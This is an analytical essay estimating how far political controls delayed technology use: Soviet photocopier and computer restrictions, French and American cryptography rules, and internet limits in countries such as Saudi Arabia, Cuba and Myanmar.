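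Mikoyan dates the special procedures for photocopiers to the early 1960s and attributes them to the Communist Party's propaganda department and the KGB's Fifth Directorate, which policed ideology. Either the date or the directorate must be slightly wrong. Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, shows that the KGB's original Fifth Directorate handled industrial counterintelligence and merged into another directorate in February 1960. The KGB did not create the ideological Fifth Directorate until 1967.

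The state already had an organisation that could supervise copying. Every institution that held secrets had a secret department, called the First department from 1965. Its staff registered, stored and reproduced secret documents, and other employees could get them only from these staff. Lezina found such departments even in bakeries, dairies and sewing factories. The KGB supervised the departments, whose rule book grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987.

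### How the copier rules worked in practice

The KGB could not stop state institutions from importing copiers, so it tried to control each machine after it arrived. To copy an article for his magazine, Mikoyan needed a form signed by the director or deputy director of his institute. After a while he got permission to sign the forms himself.

Operators at the institute took bribes to copy philosophy and the songs of the popular singer Vladimir Vysotsky, although Mikoyan knew of no case there that involved politically dangerous texts. The director, who expected to be blamed for any illegal copying, strictly forbade it, but this only led operators to charge larger bribes. KGB officers sometimes tested printing offices by trying to use the machines without a pass. They often succeeded, and their superiors then scolded the office for its lack of vigilance. Mikoyan thinks only the KGB and the party's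 central offices may have followed the rules strictly.

The rules had changed little by 1987, when a journalist described the offices of the newspaper *Moscow News* in *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, an article in The Christian Science Monitor. Six Xerox machines stood in a back room, and the head of the secretariat had to inspect and approve anything anyone wanted to copy. The journalist got around this rule several times by smiling. Staff members let themselves into the locked room after hours to make their own copies.

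The controls ended in stages. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government allowed private cooperatives in the late 1980s, it barred them from making copying equipment (Lane, 1990, *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*). In 1989 the Interior Ministry planned to give up its control of copiers. On 18 November that year, the party's ruling committee approved in principle the Politburo's *On Additional Measures in the Informational Sphere* (1989), which proposed letting citizens and cooperatives use copying equipment for any lawful material. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, was one of the proposal's four signatories. The committee left the practical steps to the government.

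The length of the delay depends on what counts as use. Soviet institutions had copiers by the 1960s, so the first organisations to own one were at most a few years late. But until 1989, the rules restricted anyone who wanted to copy a page without asking permission. Office workers and library readers in the West had easy access to copiers by about 1970, so the raw lag was roughly 20 years. Policy caused much of it, since many copiers were already installed but kept in locked rooms. Copiers would have been scarce even without the locks, because Soviet factories made bad ones and imports cost foreign currency. A reasonable estimate of the delay for the public is therefore 10 to 20 years, though it was shorter for people who knew an operator they could bribe.

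### The campaign against cybernetics

Soviet officials first treated computing as an ideological enemy. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked Americans for their fascination with computers. *Time* magazine had just put one on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Gerovitch (2015) explains in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill and the cover gave them material. The press soon extended the attack to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies.

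The attack on cybernetics ended within a few years of Stalin's death in 1953. A younger generation admired science and engineering, and reformers hoped that computers could rescue economic planning. In October 1961, in time for a party congress, Soviet scientists published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. *Ruling the World* (Gerovitch, 2009) describes how a subject the Soviet Union had rejected because it was popular in America became part of official doctrine.

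The campaign explains little of the lag of the 1980s. While it lasted, Sergei Lebedev and his team were building the first Soviet computer, the MESM. Their later BESM-6 was faster than all but the most powerful Western machines when it started work in 1968, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). It used transistors when Western manufacturers were moving to integrated circuits, so its strength was more in its design than in its components. Designers of large computers had mostly recovered any time they had lost in the early 1950s 15 years later.

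### Why the Soviet Union built no national network

Anatolii Kitov, a Soviet engineer and colonel, was apparently the first person to propose a national computer network for civilian use. In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, Peters (2009) traces how Soviet economists and computer scientists repeatedly tried and failed to build one. He attributes the failure partly to state bodies fighting each other over resources. Gerovitch attributes it to the hierarchy of power itself.

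The computer network was meant for planners and factories, and its supporters expected it to strengthen central control. Unlike copiers, which the state kept locked away, it failed because ministries and managers did not want it. Factory directors were rewarded for meeting the plan, and new equipment could interrupt production for months. Accurate data also put them at risk, because planners who could see hidden stocks and spare capacity would set higher targets the next year.

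This explanation fits the statistics on automated management systems, the computer systems that Soviet organisations installed from the 1970s. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987) gives the number of new installations in each five-year plan.

| Purpose of the system | 1971–75 | 1976–80 | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a technical process | 564 | 1,306 | 2,611 |
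| Managing an enterprise | 838 | 389 | 296 |
| Managing a ministry | 168 | 92 | 60 |

Installations of computers that controlled a furnace or a chemical plant more than quadrupled, while installations of those that reported on managers' work fell by almost two-thirds. If the state had been holding computers back out of fear of the public, that would not explain so large a difference, since both kinds were in guarded state workplaces.

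### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s Soviet leaders gave up trying to surpass Western computers with original designs. According to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*, a KGB-assisted project to clone the IBM System/360 began in 1968. The resulting Ryad computers became a joint programme of the Soviet Union and its East European allies in the early 1970s.

Copying Western computers saved design work and let Soviet users run software written for IBM machines. It also guaranteed a lag, since engineers could not start copying a computer before the original existed. The CIA paper concluded that even a successful policy of following the West would keep the Soviet Union at least one generation of technology behind. As integrated circuits became denser, engineers also found it harder to work out how they had been made. The Soviet Union chose to copy in order to get more computers, so the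 resulting lag does not count as an effect of restriction.

### The lag in 1986

The CIA paper reports the findings of a conference at Airlie House, Virginia, on 12 and 13 November 1986. The participants included executives from AT&T and McKinsey, government officials and academic specialists on Soviet computing. They put the Soviet lag in microelectronics, computers and telecommunications at five to ten years, and more in some fields. In microelectronics, the Soviet Union was at least two generations, or about five years, behind the United States and Japan. Software for particular jobs was the weakest area.

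The lag in use was even larger. Large factories commonly had a mainframe for payroll and stock control, but used it less intensively than Western firms did. Soviet industry made almost no personal computers until the mid-1980s. The 8-bit Agat, modelled on a Western machine, cost up to 3,000 rubles, while Western computers sold for hundreds of dollars. At the average monthly wage of 190 rubles reported by The Christian Science Monitor, 3,000 rubles was nearly 16 months' pay.

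Gorbachev's government planned to produce 1.1 million personal computers by 1990, about one for every 260 people, and to send 500,000 of them to schools. It had already made a computing course compulsory for 9th and 10th graders in 1985. Video recorders had reached more homes than computers had. The CIA cites an estimate of 300,000 recorders in 1986, enough for well under 1% of Soviet households.

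The participants expected the Soviet Union to still be five to ten years behind in 1995 and its political institutions to have changed little, but it dissolved in 1991. Their description of 1986 is more reliable than their forecast, because Soviet officials and authors were making many of the same complaints in print.

### How much of the lag was deliberate control?

The conference blamed the lag mainly on the economic system, which did not reward people for developing or using information technology. Lack of money or scientists was not the problem, since the Soviet Union had the world's largest research establishment and had been spending heavily on computing since the 1960s. The lag was smallest where the state could run one concentrated programme, as in some telecommunications and microcircuit projects, and largest where many suppliers had to improve together, as in software, printers,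 maintenance and training. Western computing also had a huge commercial market to pay for new generations of chips. Military uses made up only about 7% of the value of Western chip production, whereas Soviet industry was built around military needs.

Pocket calculators are the best evidence for the conference's view. A calculator can't print a leaflet or send a message, so the KGB had no reason to fear it. Soviet industry could have supplied engineers with large numbers of them, but it made only a few simple models. Personal computers would probably have been scarce for the same reasons, even if no official had worried about their use.

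Western export controls caused another part of the lag. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 members in 1989. COMPUTE!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989) reported that CoCom lifted its restrictions on computers of the IBM AT class from 15 August that year. IBM had introduced the AT in 1984, so the rules delayed legal purchases of such machines in the Soviet bloc by about five years. The controls must have added less than that to the overall lag, because Soviet agencies obtained Western technology through Eastern Europe, bought from Japanese and other suppliers, and stole some of what they could not buy. Export controls had more effect on production equipment and know-how, which are hard to use without the seller's help.

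The Soviet government also deliberately restricted technology to keep political control. Conference participants thought that Soviet leaders would probably give up some uses of microcomputers and printers to keep control, and they listed import restrictions among the reasons why few consumers would own a computer before the early 1990s. In 1982 the government had cut off direct dialling of international calls. But it was also buying, copying and stealing computers for its factories and teaching teenagers to program. The participants attributed the small impact of home computers in 1986 to shortages of equipment, maintenance and training.

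The CIA paper does not divide the lag by cause, so any split is a rough judgement. Of a ten-year lag, deliberate political control probably accounts for one to three years, export controls for another one to three, and the economic system for the remaining four to eight. The figure for political control is probably near one year for computers in industry, which the state was eager to have, and near three for home computers, printers and modems. Political control may have added almost nothing to the lag in the design of the machines themselves.

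These shares depend on the other causes staying as they were. If the party had dropped every political restriction in 1975 but kept the planned economy, the gain would have been small because factories would still have made few personal computers. In a market economy, the restrictions would have mattered far more, because firms would have been trying to sell computers to people who were not allowed to use them freely.

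The largest objection to the estimate is that the planned economy was itself a means of political control. The conference argued that faster progress required decentralisation, which would have reduced the party's power, and expected the party to refuse. Counting this refusal as a restriction on computers would attribute most of the lag to politics. But the refusal also held back cars and clothing. A narrower measure, which counts only domestic restrictions on computers in particular, allows a comparison with bans elsewhere.

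The spread of computers in the 1990s does not show whether Western export rules, Soviet controls or the planned economy had mattered most, because all three weakened at almost the same time. CoCom relaxed its export rules in August 1989, the Politburo agreed to lift the controls on copiers in November, and the planned economy collapsed over the next two years.

### What the controls cost

The copier rules most clearly hurt researchers. At Fridkin's institute, new foreign journals went on display each week, and after 1957 a scientist who wanted to study an article at home had to copy it out or photograph it. Mikoyan says the need for formal permission hindered research fellows and many officials. Enforcement also took up the time of directors who signed forms, clerks who guarded machines and KGB officers who tested the clerks.

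Copier control was one part of a much wider system of secrecy. Lezina cites an estimate that up to 70% of the legal acts in force in the late 1980s were secret. Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy made the regime safer but, beyond a certain point, weakened the state's ability to get things done. Mikoyan gives an example from the bureau that designed MiG fighters. Its staff had been told that its location was a military secret, but then an American aviation magazine in the bureau's library printed a map of the site. Managers moved that issue to a restricted room, which kept the map only from Soviet engineers, since the Americans already had it.

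Soviet industry was held back mostly by the country's general lag in computing, and deliberate control was a minor cause of that lag. Soviet officials hoped that computer-aided design would cut product development time by 50 to 80%, as it had in some American industries. Because the labour force was hardly growing, almost all Soviet economic growth for the rest of the century had to come from higher productivity. The conference found highly automated factories but described them as islands among ageing plants. It expected the country to go on exporting mainly raw materials.

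The armed forces suffered less at first, because they got first claim on good components and their engineers were skilled at building effective weapons from dated ones. Making do with dated components became harder as weapons came to depend on computing. Computers and software made up less than 2% of the development cost of the F-4, the main American fighter of the 1960s, but more than 40% for the later F-18. Soviet commanders had long used larger numbers of men and weapons to make up for lower quality, and participants at the conference doubted that they could do so for much longer.

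## Did controls on cryptography delay its use at home?

Encryption is harder to control than the copiers that Soviet officials could lock up, because it is mathematics that anyone with a computer can run. France nevertheless required its residents to get permission before encrypting a message, which probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary French firms by two to four years. The United States restricted only exports, but its rules still weakened products that Americans bought and probably delayed strong encryption in everyday software by two to five years. An estimate in the legal literature that American agencies gained more than 20 years of delay is much too high.

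### Why key length mattered

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and an attacker who finds no flaw in the method has to try keys one by one. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and each added bit doubles the number. That makes 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, and about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys.

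*Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning 1997) describes how two students cracked 40-bit keys. Damien Doligez, a French student, took eight days with 120 workstations and a few supercomputers. In early 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, took 3.5 hours with 250 computers, which tested 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes 11 hours and trying every 56-bit key takes 82 years. Two years later, however, a special-purpose machine working with 100,000 PCs found a 56-bit key in less than 23 hours (Bradner 1999). Even a machine that could try all 56-bit keys in a day would need about 10^19 years to try all 128-bit keys. A government that allowed 40-bit keys but forbade 128-bit keys was therefore forbidding encryption that nobody could break by trying keys, while allowing encryption that students could break.

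### Permission to encrypt in France

France had long treated encryption as a military technology. A telecommunications law of 29 December 1990 set up two procedures for civilian use (Barel 2007). People had to file a declaration if they only wanted to prove who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it, but they needed the prime minister's prior authorisation if they wanted to keep the contents secret.

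Accounts of the penalties differ. The Register's *France to end severe encryption restrictions* reports fines of 6,000 to 500,000 francs ($1,000 to $89,300) and two to six months in jail. In Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 40077*, a written question to the industry minister in June 1996, member of parliament Michel Terrot described the penalty as a fine for a minor offence. He argued that such a small fine would not deter a terrorist or a drug trafficker. Meanwhile, honest users could not legally publish a key for PGP, a free program for encrypting email.

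The minister replied that parliament had just passed a more liberal law, dated 26 July 1996. The law freed encryption used only to authenticate messages. For secret messages, it introduced trusted third parties, licensed organisations that would hold a copy of each user's key and give it to authorised officials on request. Software that kept messages secret in any other way remained illegal without individual authorisation.

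The government was still issuing the decrees for this law in early 1998. The decrees let people freely use keys of up to 40 bits, although suppliers still had to declare their products. Yann Galut, another member of parliament, had already objected that French intelligence services could read 40-bit messages in real time, so requiring even a declaration was pointless. In its answer (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 7158*), the government conceded that Germany, Britain and the United States had no legal means of controlling the use of encryption. It expected those countries to need such means soon, and called minimum controls inevitable.

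For stronger keys, France needed a working system of third parties, which no country had tried before on such a scale. An article on the website Praxagora (1998) describes the order of 13 March 1998 that set out their duties. They had to operate in France, employ some people with security clearances, and check the identity of staff entering a guarded zone. The order also recommended splitting the decoding information between two operators. All this would have been expensive, and customers had little reason to pay for it when they could store their own keys for free. The rules also applied to visitors, so an American salesman needed permission to bring in a laptop with ordinary encryption software.

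### Why France changed course

On 19 January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would lift all restrictions on the use of encryption. Parliament would need time to change the law, so in the meantime the government raised the limit on key length from 40 to 128 bits (Blocman 1999, *French Government Keen to Promote the Development of Internet in France*). The decrees followed on 17 March. Jospin had earlier promised only 56 bits, according to *Question écrite n° 12115* (Assemblée nationale). Full freedom of use became law in 2004 (Magnin 2023, *Regulation on cryptographic products*).

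Jospin's two reasons were that the 1996 law severely restricted encryption without helping the authorities fight crime effectively, and that it risked isolating France from its main partners. His reasons appear in English in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999).

The parliamentary record supports both reasons. In November 1998 the deputy Patrice Martin-Lalande wrote that many companies in the market seemed to ignore the rules completely, and that unapproved products, often of doubtful quality, were spreading quickly, even among the general public (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 21359*, which includes the government's reply). On isolation, another deputy had warned that a key-deposit system in France alone would penalise French firms in their dealings abroad (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 13338*).

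Praxagora (1999) reports a less flattering explanation from the American cryptography expert Stewart Baker. He thought civil liberties groups had little influence, and that companies wanting to use or sell encryption had more. The European Union, Germany and the Nordic countries had also criticised France. Above all, Baker thought, France hated to hear that it was backward in computer networking.

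The government still wanted to read criminals' messages. It planned to make people hand over decrypted text when a court asked for it, penalize those who refused, and give investigators better technical equipment. Unlike the old rules, which had applied to everybody, these measures applied to suspects.

### How far did France fall behind its neighbours?

The longest possible delay was about eight years, for a law-abiding person who wanted PGP when it appeared in 1991 and waited until 1999. Few people were in that position. Most later use of encryption came with commerce on the web, which was only beginning in the mid-1990s. Denning cites a count from December 1996 in which 10% of 648,613 public websites offered SSL, the standard method of encrypting web traffic. For this use, the delay was at most about four years, counting from 1995.

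France's neighbours did not have strong encryption everywhere either. American export rules limited the standard foreign versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers to 40-bit encryption, so a German who used one had no better protection than a French user. But Germans were free to add stronger encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) describes Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that sold banks 128-bit encryption for online customers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software.

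An ordinary French company that obeyed the law could not freely buy such a product until 1999, two to four years after a German company could, and the estimated delay is based on that gap. The delay was shorter for companies that obtained authorisation and close to zero for the many users who ignored the rules.

France still trailed long afterwards. The monitoring company Pingdom counted 19,275 secure websites in France in 2010, compared with 71,312 in Germany and 86,878 in Britain. According to OECD figures, the number of secure servers worldwide grew by about 20% a year in the years before 2014. At that rate, France was about seven years behind Germany and eight behind Britain. This raw lag is about twice as long as the period in which the French rules could have held back web commerce, so most of it must have other causes. For instance, French companies may have sold less online or put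 more of their websites on servers abroad.

### American export rules and American products

The United States has never had a law against using encryption at home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. But until 1996 it classified most encryption as a munition, under Cold War rules it had coordinated through CoCom. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decision. The department generally allowed 40-bit keys and made exceptions for some banks and foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

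Software companies argued that it was impractical to develop separate products for Americans and foreigners. A single version sold everywhere had to satisfy the export rules, so American customers got the weaker encryption too. Companies had an interest in saying this, but the Commerce Department and the NSA partly agreed in a 1996 study. They concluded that export controls might have discouraged American producers from improving security in general-purpose software. This finding, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, is hard to dismiss as lobbying because the NSA co-wrote the study.

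Web browsers are the main counterexample, because Netscape made separate American and export versions. The American version of Navigator 3.0 offered 128-bit and 168-bit keys. Browsers and servers negotiated the strongest method they shared, so an American with the strong version could still reach a foreign site that used export software, but with only 40-bit protection. Foreigners could get around the limit with SafePassage, an add-on made outside the United States that upgraded a 40-bit browser to 128 bits. The controls therefore mattered less for browsers, where encryption was a selling point, than for word processors, email programs and operating systems, where it was an extra that companies could leave out.

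The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys and let government agencies hold copies of them. Manufacturers could export the chip, but its encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not check it. The chip also required special hardware and gave users no way to recover their own lost keys. After heavy criticism, the administration switched to software and let private organisations hold the keys, an arrangement it called key recovery.

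The table shows how the rules for commercial exports changed, based on Denning and the Congressional Research Service. Embargoed countries remained excluded throughout.

| Date | Keys that companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40 bits |
| August 1995 (proposal) | 64 bits with key recovery |
| October 1996 | 56 bits for up to two years if the company planned key recovery; any length with key recovery |
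| 1998 | 56 bits after one review, without key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length after a technical review |

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, but gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. By the end of January 1997, only three companies had general licences to export strong encryption under the new rules. France, which had been the country most committed to key recovery, then reversed its position, leaving the United States and Britain nearly alone in supporting it.

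In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop the limits on key length for most buyers, and the new regulations took effect the following January. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, shows that licence applications for encryption fell by 37%, to 1,094, in the first fiscal year affected. Officials approved 842 (worth about $1.9 billion), denied nine (worth about $3 million) and returned the rest without a decision. The controls that remained now stopped very few sales.

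### Did American agencies gain 20 years?

Banisar (1999) makes the strongest claim about these policies in *Stopping Science*, writing that American agencies had delayed the widespread adoption of encryption "for over twenty years", or since the late 1970s. He has good evidence that the NSA tried. In 1977 it told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, that federal law gave the NSA complete control over cryptography. In 1978 it used a law on secret inventions to silence two inventors outside the agency, one of whom planned to sell a voice scrambler for $100. In 1979 its director, Bobby Inman, publicly called for limits on the discussion of cryptography.

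These efforts had little lasting effect on research. The foundation's lawyers did not accept the NSA's claim, and the agency settled for reviewing the technical merits of grant proposals. Once the secrecy orders became public, the agency withdrew them, calling them "mistakes". A study group recommended that researchers submit their papers to the NSA voluntarily, but by 1999 almost nobody without ties to the agency was doing so.

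The NSA had more influence on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. IBM had developed a cipher with a 128-bit key, but reportedly cut the key to 56 bits after talking to the NSA. The shorter key made the standard easier to break, but it did not necessarily mean that fewer people used encryption, since companies now had an official method to build into their products. By the end of 1996, 44% of the encryption products on the world market used DES.

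Low demand is the main problem with the 20-year figure. Most people had no computer network to protect until the 1990s. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, where Banisar was a senior fellow, wrote in 1999 that until recently there had been "little non-governmental demand" for encryption. American companies could legally use keys of any length at home, yet in 1995 only 17% encrypted data to keep it confidential, according to a US Chamber of Commerce estimate cited by Denning.

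If the controls had been holding back a large demand, use should have jumped once they ended in 2000. World Bank figures in FRED's *Secure Internet Servers for High Income OECD Countries* instead show steady growth, from 116 secure servers per million people in 2001 to 730 in 2009, an average of 26% a year. The series starts too late to show a jump in 2000. But OECD figures show that growth accelerated markedly only in 2014, and the number of secure servers rose by 72% in the year to June 2018. Free certificates and browser warnings about unencrypted sites are more likely to have caused that later growth than the end of the controls.

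Banisar's claim is more plausible for encryption that people would have received without asking for it. Most users keep the settings that come with their software, so low demand in 1995 would not have mattered if every email program had encrypted messages automatically. Companies might have built such programs sooner if they could have exported them. But ordinary people did not use networked software in large numbers until around 1995, and the export limits ended in January 2000, so the controls could have delayed automatic encryption for the mass market by about five years at most. Companies would have needed some time to develop it anyway, so a reasonable estimate of the delay is two to five years.

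### Foreign products filled the gap

Export controls work only if foreigners cannot make the same thing. Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University, searched for encryption products made outside the United States and found 805 from 35 countries by May 1999, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, and the products the researchers examined were on average about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that consulted with the government on export policy, paid for part of the research. The products existed regardless of who funded the research, but the count does not measure how many people used each one.

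The Bureau of Export Administration relied on this difference to defend the controls. It argued that a small group of leading companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, so rules that bound those companies could still be effective. Denning reports that American firms made about three-quarters of the general-purpose software on foreign markets, although markets for specialised encryption software were more national. Foreign products could thus help a bank or a criminal who went looking for encryption, while most computer users got whatever encryption came with their American software.

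Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the survey 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The earlier survey had found 805 foreign products, and they attribute the fall to the internet, because people who can download a product from anywhere have less need for a local one. Neither survey was complete, so both counts are minimums. France had 41 products, the fourth-highest number outside the United States, so its old restrictions had not permanently crippled French producers.

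Schneier and colleagues used their results to argue against laws that would force companies to build in access for the police. They wrote that serious criminals would switch to a foreign product, and the law would mostly affect people who did not care enough to switch. Governments have continued to seek such access. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. In March 2025 French deputies rejected a measure that would have forced messaging services to give investigators access. European Union governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages from their joint position late that year, but negotiations over the law continued into 2026.

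### What the controls cost

Denning reports two contemporary estimates of the cost to American business, which differ by a factor of several thousand. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a coalition of chief executives from 12 large American computer companies, warned that $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue could be at stake by 2000. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, thought nobody could estimate the cost with confidence, but it considered a minimum of a few million dollars a year plausible and expected the figure to grow.

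The industry figure makes sense only if customers would have refused whole computer systems because the encryption was weak. A presidential advisory committee did find in 1998 that many business customers would not buy software without encryption. Brokat used strong encryption to win its first customers, then sold them so much other banking software that encryption soon made up 10% or less of its revenue. American companies lost those other sales too. But the 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets, which is hard to reconcile with losses near the top of the industry's range.

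Nobody seems to have estimated the French losses. Galut listed extra costs and delays for software sellers, and warned that weak encryption exposed French companies to industrial espionage and hacking.

The American rules also caused a security problem that outlasted them by 15 years. To meet the export limits, programmers had built weak modes into web software, some with public keys of only 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed above, because an attacker can break the most common type by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. By 1997 experts were recommending more than 768 bits. Many servers still accepted the weak modes in 2015, when researchers published two attacks that exploited those modes, FREAK in March and Logjam in May.

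In both FREAK and Logjam, an attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters their opening messages so that they agree on an export-grade key. With FREAK, the attacker could then factor that key with about $100 of rented computing and read the traffic. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when first tested. Logjam attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, and about 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to it. Both attacks could affect Americans using the latest software at home, whom the export rules were never meant to restrict.

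## How long did governments keep their people off the internet?

In the 1990s and 2000s several governments let universities and state offices connect to the internet while keeping most of the public off it. Saudi Arabia's government probably delayed public use by two to three years, Cuba's by two to six and Myanmar's by four to seven. North Korea's has so far delayed it by at least a decade and probably by about 20 years. Most autocracies were less strict. Around 2000 the average autocracy was about four years behind the average democracy, and politics explains less than half of that lag.

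### Democracies and autocracies

Milner used data from about 190 countries for 1991 to 2001. In 2000, an average of 12% of people were online in democracies and 2% in autocracies. Democracies tend to be richer, so she also compared countries with similar incomes. In every income group, democracies had a larger share of people online.

Converting a gap in users into a lag in years requires the speed at which use was growing. In one of Milner's regressions, the number of users per inhabitant grows by a factor of e^0.465, or 1.59, each year if other conditions stay the same. The time an autocracy with 2% online would need to reach 12% is therefore:

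ln(12/2) / 0.465 ≈ 3.9 years

The table applies the same formula to each income group.

| Countries | Online in democracies, 2000 | Online in autocracies, 2000 | Implied lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 2% | 3.9 |
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% | 2.4 |
| High income | almost 30% | 17% | 1.2 |

The lag across all countries is longer than in any one group because autocracies are more often poor. The estimate for rich countries is probably too low, since growth in internet use slows as it nears its ceiling.

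Milner uses regressions to separate the effects of politics and income more carefully. The regressions control for income per head, population and the share of people living in cities. Some also control for telephone lines, privatisation of the telephone company, war, or internet use in the rest of the world. They also compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything that stayed constant, such as geography.

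Politics still mattered. Each point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 raised the natural log of the number of users by 0.038. A complete autocracy that became a full democracy would gain 20 × 0.038 = 0.76, which multiplies the number of users by 2.1. At the usual growth rate of 0.465 a year, that increase would take 1.6 years. Controlling for telephone lines as well raises the figure to 1.8 years. Most pairs of countries differ by less than 20 points, so the typical delay would be shorter.

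These controls cannot show that restrictions caused the delay, because Milner measured how democratic each country was, not what its government did about the internet. She lists policies that would slow adoption, such as compulsory registration and high prices. Jordan's government, for example, used taxes and a telephone monopoly to keep the internet expensive, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. But she also points out that autocrats cannot credibly promise to leave the internet alone, so private companies may invest less, which slows adoption even if the government never imposes a rule.

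Comparing each country with itself also doesn't separate democracy's effect from that of changes that arrived with it, such as economic reform. Milner cites an earlier study by the political scientist Pippa Norris, who found that democracy had no significant effect on internet use in 2000 once she accounted for income and other social conditions.

The early data are also rough. Milner puts internet use in Saudi Arabia below 1% in 2000, while the United Nations' *Internet usage* (2023), a table of International Telecommunication Union data, lists 2.2%. At the growth rate above, that gap equals at least 1.7 years, about as much as the entire estimated effect of politics. Errors for single countries partly cancel out in an average, but they matter a great deal in comparisons between countries.

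Stier (2017), in *Internet diffusion and regime type*, ran a separate regression for each year from 1996 to 2013. Democracies were ahead in internet diffusion at first, but autocracies gradually caught up. By 2013 the difference was no longer significant, and monarchies were ahead of democracies. Stier argues that autocracies adopt the internet at similar rates to democracies once its economic benefits outweigh the risk that it will bring democracy.

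Together, the two studies suggest that autocratic politics delayed internet use by one to two years around 2000, but little or not at all by 2013. A ceiling on internet use cannot by itself explain why autocracies caught up. When adoption follows an S-shaped curve, a fixed lag in years produces the widest gap in users around the middle of the curve. The world average was 28.5% in 2010 and 40% in 2015, so a lag of several years should have been easy to see.

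### Comparing closed countries with their neighbours

An average for all autocracies can hide a few governments that kept almost everyone offline. The table compares each of three such governments with a more open neighbour. Each entry is roughly how many years earlier the neighbour had the same share of people online, assuming steady growth between the published figures.

| Country and neighbour | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 |
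|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia behind the United Arab Emirates | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cuba behind the Dominican Republic | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Myanmar behind Laos | no data | 5 | 7–8 | 3 | 1–2 |

These are raw lags, so they include the effects of poverty and sanctions. The Cuban entries for 2005 and 2010 are too low, because the official figures for those years include people who could reach only a domestic network.

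### Saudi Arabia waited for its filters

Saudi Arabia had the internet for years before the public could use it. Al-Tawil's *The Internet in Saudi Arabia* dates the first connection to 1993, when a university in Dhahran got email over a slow line. A government commission began to study public access in January 1996. It recommended sending all web traffic through filters at the state science agency in Riyadh, and the cabinet agreed in April 1997. Local companies began connecting the public in early 1999.

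Human Rights Watch's *The Internet In The Mideast And North Africa* attributes the delay largely to the authorities' determination to have controls in place first. In February 1998, after describing the filters, the head of the science agency said, "That is why we have not rushed into providing this service." Internet companies also had to wait for the ministry that ran the telephone network, which did not connect them until it became the Saudi Telecom Company in late 1998.

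Saudis could legally own a computer and a modem, so those with enough money dialled internet companies abroad. A 1998 estimate put their number at about 30,000. A call to Bahrain cost $0.60 to $0.80 a minute, so five hours online a month cost $180 to $240. When local service began, Human Rights Watch put the price of the same five hours at $36 to $44. Al-Tawil's early count of users after local service began includes about 30,000 customers of local companies, no more than the estimated number who had already been dialling abroad.

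The United Arab Emirates is a useful comparison for Saudi Arabia because it was the first Gulf state to offer internet access. InternetNews' *Saudi Arabia’s Online Population Explosion* reports that the Emirates started more than three years before Saudi Arabia and that other Gulf states soon followed. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United Arab Emirates* shows 0.4% of people online in 1996 and 3.3% in 1997. Saudi Arabia was at 2.2% in 2000, a little over three years behind the Emirates.

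The lag behind the Emirates then grew to six years by 2005, long after the Saudi public had gained access. The Emirates were smaller and richer, which probably explains much of the gap. Saudi controls may have contributed, since all foreign traffic had to pass through a single gateway, which Al-Tawil calls a major bottleneck. The whole country initially shared a foreign connection of about 4 megabits a second. But Saudi Arabia soon overtook Oman, another Gulf monarchy. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of people online rose from 2.2% to 12.7% in Saudi Arabia and from 3.5% to 6.7% in Oman.

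The Saudi government therefore probably delayed public use by two to three years. The low end is close to the 21 months between the cabinet's approval and the start of service, and the high end is close to the lag behind the Emirates in 2000. This may overstate the effect of filtering. *Development and growth of the internet*, an extract on al-bab from a 2009 book by the journalist Brian Whitaker, suggests that the filters kept religious conservatives from opposing the internet more strongly. They had fought the introduction of television, which began in 1965 only after King Faisal promised to respect "Islamic modesty". If Whitaker is right, the government might have allowed public use even later without filters.

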